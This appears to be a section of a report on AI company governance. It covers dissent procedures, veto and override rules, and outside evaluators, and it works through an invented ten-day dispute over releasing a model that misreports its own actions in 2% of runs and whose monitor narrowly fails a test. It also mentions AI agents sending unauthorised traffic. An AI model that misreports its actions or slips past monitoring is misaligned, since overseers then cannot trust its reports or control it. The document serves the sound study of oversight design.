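In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. The reports may also help prevent lawsuits by telling managers what to fix. Or well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The data can't fully separate these explanations. The researchers got the data from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines and publicised the favourable result (NAVEX Global, 2019).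 NAVEX would have had less reason to publicise an unfavourable result, though that doesn't make this one wrong.

The complaints also differ from most release disputes. They covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which managers usually agree are wrong, so an investigation can establish what happened without settling a disagreement about standards. A researcher who thinks a 2% failure rate is too high is asking managers to change their standard.

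The research still gives a board good reason to ask questions if the company releases ten models and no one objects to any of them in writing.

### What experts and staff think

In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 (55%) responded, rating 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. On average, they agreed with every statement, including that companies should appoint a chief risk officer and have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Some measures, such as assessing risks before release and having outsiders audit models, had the support of 98% of respondents.

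The missing replies probably don't change the basic result for the most popular measures. If all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, support would still have been about 54%. But the authors chose whom to invite, and people willing to answer 50 questions about AI governance may favor it more than most.

The survey also can't rank the measures very well, because an expert could support a chief risk officer, an internal audit team and dozens of other measures without choosing between them. Questions about what each expert would give up, such as whether they would accept a month's delay in return for an independent audit, would have been more informative. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, as a record that these experts widely supported independent control before the disputes of 2024 to 2026. The bank research is better evidence on whether such control works.

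Staff surveys can show how many people had an objection and kept it to themselves, which hotlines and dissent files can't. The NRC has asked its employees about this for years. An AI company could usefully ask staff whether they had doubted a recent release, whether they had told anyone, and what happened next. Asking only whether they "feel able to speak up" would measure confidence more than behaviour.

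The employees with most to fear may be the least willing to answer a survey. Suppose 30% of a company's staff are afraid to object, but only 40% of them complete the survey, compared with 70% of their colleagues. Only about 20% of respondents would then be people who are afraid. An outside organisation could probably reduce this error by running the survey and keeping individual answers from the employer, and it could ask the same questions at several companies.

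A survey could also include a small experiment. The company would show product managers the same objection to an imaginary release, but tell a random half that it came from a safety researcher and the rest that it came from a fellow product manager. If the second group took the objection more seriously, the company would know that its managers discount safety staff because of their role. The managers might behave differently with a real launch date approaching, but unlike the students choosing an airline pilot, they are the people who make such decisions.

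## Proposed procedures for AI companies, applied to one disputed release

If creating a new title or committee isn't enough, a useful proposal also has to specify what the people appointed can do and how quickly. The published proposals differ most on who can stop a decision and whom that person works for.

### What the proposals ask for

Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with steps that a company could take alone. The company would name one person responsible for each important decision, and publish a map of who can stop what and who can override a stop. Before acting, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that names anyone who overrode a warning but not the people who gave it. The supervisor's power to stop a release would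 come later, first through a contract and eventually through a law.

They also want companies to publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. Checking doesn't have to be faster than building, but if the gap widens, the company may be training its next model with questions about the last one still unanswered. They call this backlog "review debt". In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

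The proposal cites fifty older practices, from football referees to the two-key system for nuclear weapons. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that these examples are illustrations and don't show that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues propose a procedure for models that a company uses internally. One team would test the model, restrict access to it and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether staff could use the model, and for what. They prefer a board of outside experts, who have fewer conflicts of interest than employees, and suggest that government officials could do this for the most dangerous models. They acknowledge that an outside board achieves little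 if somebody else can overrule or disband it. OpenAI dismissed one of the co-authors, Mikita Balesni, in 2026.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, but might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go a few hours later to the project's board, which could extend or end the pause. At set checkpoints, such as before internal use, the board would need a supermajority to let the model continue. If that meant four votes out of five, two members could block it.

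She recognises that someone could use such pauses for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. Unlike a company, a government project could also set a single standard for pausing without losing customers to a domestic rival.

Jonas Schuett has applied the "three lines of defence" model from corporate risk management to AI companies. The first line is the research and product managers who create and manage the risks. Risk specialists in the second line advise and challenge them. The third line, internal audit, checks both and reports to the board. Auditors would not normally decide on a release, but they could find out whether objections had reached the person who did. Schuett's 2023 survey found wide support for internal audit. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants it, but notes that few people have expertise in both auditing and AI.

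In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's team has six people, working for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the promise, because OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs.

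Neither company has announced that these evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

### One dispute, ten days

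In the invented case, launch is scheduled for day 10. The new model misreports its own actions in 2% of test runs, up from 0.5%, and the safety and product teams disagree about whether monitoring will catch the failures. The procedure below combines parts of these proposals with practices from NASA, the NRC and medical manufacturing. The number of days for each step is a judgement, because nobody has compared different deadlines. Ten days is tight but possible, judging by the NRC's two trial cases under its faster process.

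The steps are the same under all four answers to "who decides?", but they do different work.

| Step | Top managers decide | Safety staff hold a veto | A board or outside body decides | A written rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: written objection | The chief executive gets it unedited | The head of safety decides whether to adopt it | The board's safety committee gets a copy | The objector identifies the limit at risk |
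| Day 2: written answer | Product staff argue that the benefits justify the risk | Product staff try to win the head of safety's consent | Product staff write for readers who don't know the model | Product staff argue that the model meets the limit |
| Day 3: agreed facts | The chief executive can ask for missing facts | The head of safety can refuse to go on without them | Directors get the background they need | Both sides concentrate on facts the rule mentions |
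| Days 4 to 6: test | The result is advice | The head of safety can reject a weak test | An outsider runs or watches the test | The result decides the matter |
| Day 7: escalation | The case goes to the chief executive | It goes there only if product staff want an override | It goes to the committee | It goes to whoever interprets the rule |
| Day 8: decision | The chief executive gives reasons | The veto stands unless the chief executive overrides it in writing | The committee votes and gives reasons | A failed test stops the launch |
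| Day 9: notice to the board | Directors learn of any rejected advice | Directors learn of any veto or override | Directors who did not vote learn the result | Directors learn of any exception |
| Day 10: date for review | A reviewer checks the chief executive's reasons | The reviewer also looks for needless vetoes | The reviewer also checks what the committee was not told | The reviewer also asks whether the limit was right |

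### Days 1 to 3: objection, answer and agreed facts

On day 1, a safety researcher writes one page that describes the problem and the evidence, asks for a particular decision, and names a result that would change the researcher's mind. The researcher sends it to the head of product and to whoever will make the decision. The Challenger inquiry found that the head of the shuttle programme never heard about the engineers' objection, which is a reason to send the page directly to the decision-maker. A researcher who fears retaliation could ask a colleague to present the case, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, although in a small team everyone may guess who wrote it.

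On day 2, the head of product replies that the monitor flagged all six known misreports from the user trial. The two sides also meet for an hour, because the hidden-profile experiments suggest that exchanging only documents might lose much of the benefit.

On day 3, they write a joint statement of facts, as NASA's dissent procedure requires. They realise that staff know about the six misreports only because the monitor flagged them, so the trial can't show how many the monitor missed. They also establish that the previous model had no monitor. The product team mentions that several customers plan to use the new model to check invoices. This use, which the safety team didn't know about, makes a false report more harmful. The same experiments support writing a joint statement, though NASA has published no figures on how well its procedure works.

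Each side then writes down what it would do if it knew the monitor's true success rate. Both would launch if at most 0.5% of runs contained a misreport that the monitor missed. This matches the previous model and is also the limit the company set for its first model. Keeping to that original limit guards against the gradual drift that NASA allowed with its O-rings. Since 2% of runs contain a misreport, the monitor has to catch at least three quarters of them to meet the limit. If the two sides had disagreed about the limit, the decision-maker would have had to choose one before seeing the result.

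### Days 4 to 6: a test that both sides accept beforehand

The company runs the model 10,000 times in an environment that records every file it opens. It needs the monitor because it has no such record when the model works on a customer's own systems. If the model misreports in 2% of runs, the test should produce about 200 misreports. The safety and product teams agree in writing that the monitor passes if it catches at least 161 of 200. A monitor that catches 75% of misreports on average would then pass about 4% of the time, while one that catches 85% would pass about 97% of the time. The teams also limit false alarms to 1% of honest runs, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch every misreport but be useless.

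Before the test, the parties need to agree on both the pass mark and how to count results. When METR (2026) measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, the result depended heavily on METR's choices about what to detect and how to treat it. Two honest teams that make those choices after seeing the data could reach opposite conclusions. The rules for drug makers also support a ban on simply repeating a failed test until it passes. An outside evaluator could run the test, in line with Apollo Research's proposal that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

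Suppose the monitor catches 156 of 200 misreports, five too few to pass, and raises few false alarms. It missed a misreport in only 44 of the 10,000 runs, or 0.44%, which is slightly better than the limit. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 0.3% and 0.6%. Product staff can argue that the best estimate is good enough, while safety staff can argue that the monitor failed a test everyone had accepted.

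### Days 7 to 10: escalation, decision and review

The heads of safety and product have until the end of day 7 to agree. If they can't, the case moves up automatically to the decision-maker, who has 24 hours to decide. If the decision-maker misses that deadline, the launch waits. The expected-loss rule supports this default when a bad release would do far more damage than a delay. For a small update that the company can withdraw within hours, a limited release would be a better default, though deciding which releases should get which default takes judgement.

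The narrow failure shows how the four answers differ. A chief executive who decides on advice can weigh the 0.44% against the drawbacks of waiting and may launch with limits. A head of safety with a veto will probably refuse a general launch, because the monitor didn't pass. A board committee could approve or refuse the launch, and directors who first saw the case on day 8 would have had little time to understand it. Under the written rule, the company can't launch until an improved monitor passes a new test. This may be too strict for a result so close to the pass mark, but a company that makes an exception for a shortfall of five misreports will find it harder to refuse one for a shortfall of eight.

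Here is the dissent record in the version where safety staff hold a veto.

The dissent record covers a general launch planned for day 10. On day 1, a safety researcher objected that the model misreported its actions in 2% of runs, up from 0.5%, and that nobody had measured how many misreports the monitor missed. The head of product answered on day 2 that the monitor had flagged all six misreports in the user trial, and that waiting two weeks would hold up customers who needed the model now. In a test on day 6, the monitor caught 156 of 200 misreports, short of the 161 it needed. On day 7, the head of safety refused a general launch but said they would accept a launch that excluded financial work.

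The chief executive then overrides the veto.

> - **Override record**, signed by the chief executive, day 8
> - Decision: We will launch to all customers on day 10, including for financial work.
> - Reasons: Our best estimate of the rate of missed misreports is 0.44%, below our limit of 0.5%. We can withdraw the model within a day.
> - Strongest point against: The monitor failed a test that I had agreed to respect, and the true rate could be 0.6%.
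> - Condition: Customers doing financial work will see a warning to check the model's claims.
> - I was wrong if: More than ten of 1,000 random sessions contain a misreport that the monitor missed.
> - Board told: day 9, with the dissent record attached
> - Review: day 40

The override record includes the best argument against the decision, so a director can check whether the chief executive understood the objection. In this case, a director might fairly ask why the company didn't exclude financial work, since the head of safety would have accepted that. The notice has to arrive before the launch to be useful, and neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor California's SB 53 guarantees that it will. One day gives directors very little time, but they can call the head of safety and delay the launch if necessary.

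By day 40, staff have read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions by hand. If the monitor misses misreports in 0.44% of sessions, there is less than a 1% chance that staff will find more than ten such sessions. If the monitor has stopped working and the rate is 2%, the chance is about 99%. The check would usually miss a smaller increase in the rate, such as to 0.8%, so a company that cared about that difference would have to read more sessions.

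Someone who took neither side should carry out the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how people made the decision, because people judged only on results can learn to avoid difficult cases, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The near-miss experiments are another reason not to judge by results alone.

### Where the kinds of evidence agree and conflict

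The evidence most consistently supports getting the objection to the decision-maker before the decision. Accident inquiries and student experiments both support this, and their weaknesses are so different that they are unlikely to have produced the same mistake. The cases from AI companies fit this too. Medical manufacturing and the way standards slipped at NASA also provide good support for setting the test beforehand.

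The evidence conflicts most over the veto. SUBSAFE and the drug maker's quality unit suggest that it works. But in some economic models advice works better, and American banks that had to appoint risk officers showed no clear reduction in risk. Part of this conflict is only apparent, because a quality unit mostly enforces agreed specifications, while an AI safety team would often veto the specification itself. The banks' risk officers also had no guaranteed power to stop a trade.

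It is reasonable to give the head of safety a veto over releases that the company can't reverse or that could kill many people. The veto could be overridden only in writing and after telling the board. For other releases, safety staff would give advice and the chief executive would have to respond to it. Someone who thinks dangerous models are rare, or that executives would appoint a timid head of safety, could reasonably prefer that safety staff only advise on all releases.

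The sources also conflict on who should read the records. The published eteplirsen file was useful to outsiders, but device makers worried that disclosure would reduce candour, and NRC staff worried about retaliation. Giving the board and the auditors the full record, and the public a later summary, would keep some of the benefits of both openness and confidentiality. This proposal is also a judgement, as no one has compared the alternatives.

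The procedure also handles only one fault at a time. A model may have several moderate risks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that no settled criteria exist for judging them together. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a release that is otherwise beneficial. So the decision-maker on day 8 still has to consider the whole model, with little help from the test.

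### When the launch date outruns the procedure

If the test results arrive on day 8 instead of day 1, the safety team can write an objection, but nobody can run a proper test before the launch. As Aghion and Tirole suggested, late results may even help the product team.

The company could remove this advantage by counting the ten days from when the safety team receives the results. If the results arrive a week late, the launch would also move back a week, unless both heads agree that the missing steps can follow a limited release. This exception shouldn't be available for an open-weight model. Product staff will argue that one late objection could then delay any launch. To address this, the company could require objectors to raise a problem within two days of seeing the evidence for it, and let the decision-maker shorten the process for minor complaints.

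Even ten full days of testing may start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Companies should therefore follow the same steps before using a model internally. If a training run seems dangerous, they need a faster response, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's immediate pause.

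### When safety staff use the veto too freely

Suppose the head of safety blocks 20 releases in two years and only one of them turns out to have a serious fault. With the earlier losses of 100 for a bad release and 5 for a delay, the vetoes broke even. If the loss from a bad release were only 10, half of the vetoes would have to be right to break even. So a company can't tell from the number of vetoes alone whether its safety team is too cautious.

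The company can limit how long each veto delays a release. A veto could lapse after seven days unless the head of safety names a test that would settle the matter, and longer holds could need approval from someone more senior. The seven-day limit is a judgement call. Over time, the tests would also show how often the concerns were justified, which the company could not learn from cancelled releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. That figure could also mislead if product staff gave way on trivial points to raise it.

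### When the safety team depends on the product budget

In the invented case, the safety team needs enough computing power for 10,000 runs, which would produce about 200 misreports. If the head of product controls the computing power and offers enough for only 2,500 runs, the test will produce about 50. The pass mark would then have to be 43 out of 50 to give a monitor that catches 75% of misreports less than a 5% chance of passing. With that pass mark, a monitor that catches 85% would pass only about half the time, compared with 97% in the larger test.

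Product staff have a reason to pay for a bigger test if they have the burden of proof, because a small one hurts them too. If safety staff instead have to prove that the monitor is inadequate, a small test helps the launch, and the head of product gains by underfunding the test. Putting the burden on those who want to release the model therefore gives the safety budget some protection, even without a separate fund.

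The Columbia inquiry's findings about NASA's safety staff are still a good reason for a separate fund. The board could set aside computing power for safety tests each year and require its own approval for any cut. The survey of Boeing's representatives suggests that pay and promotion need similar protection. The fund's size is a matter of judgement. A company could start by counting the tests its safety team wanted to run last year but couldn't.

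Outside evaluators can also become dependent on the companies they evaluate. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. This may make the models safer, but for a disputed release the company would do better to choose an evaluator whose main job is to check its claims.

### When the objection rests on secret information

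Suppose the safety researcher knows a prompt that makes the model misreport its actions in 30% of runs. Anyone who read the prompt in the dissent record could use it. If the researcher leaves it out, the head of product can reply that the objection lacks evidence.

The company could choose two people in advance, one from security and one from internal audit, who may read anything. They would try the prompt and write in the record only that it works and how often. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly recommend that a company be allowed to keep a record's contents secret, but not its existence. The chief executive should also be able to see the prompt, so as to understand the objection before deciding whether to overrule it.

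Outside evaluators already work under such restrictions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that they relied on evidence it couldn't show, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers learn how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether METR correctly interpreted the evidence, much of which METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

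According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms partly protect OpenAI from careless remarks, but an employee's private doubt about a release, which nobody else can confirm, may never appear in a report.

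The objector also needs to know whom they may tell. Tomek Korbak had already shared information with METR when he and OpenAI disagreed about what he could share. Giving every safety researcher a written list of people who may receive secret evidence, before any dispute begins, would protect both the researcher and the secret. If everyone on the list reports to the chief executive, the list should also include at least one board director.
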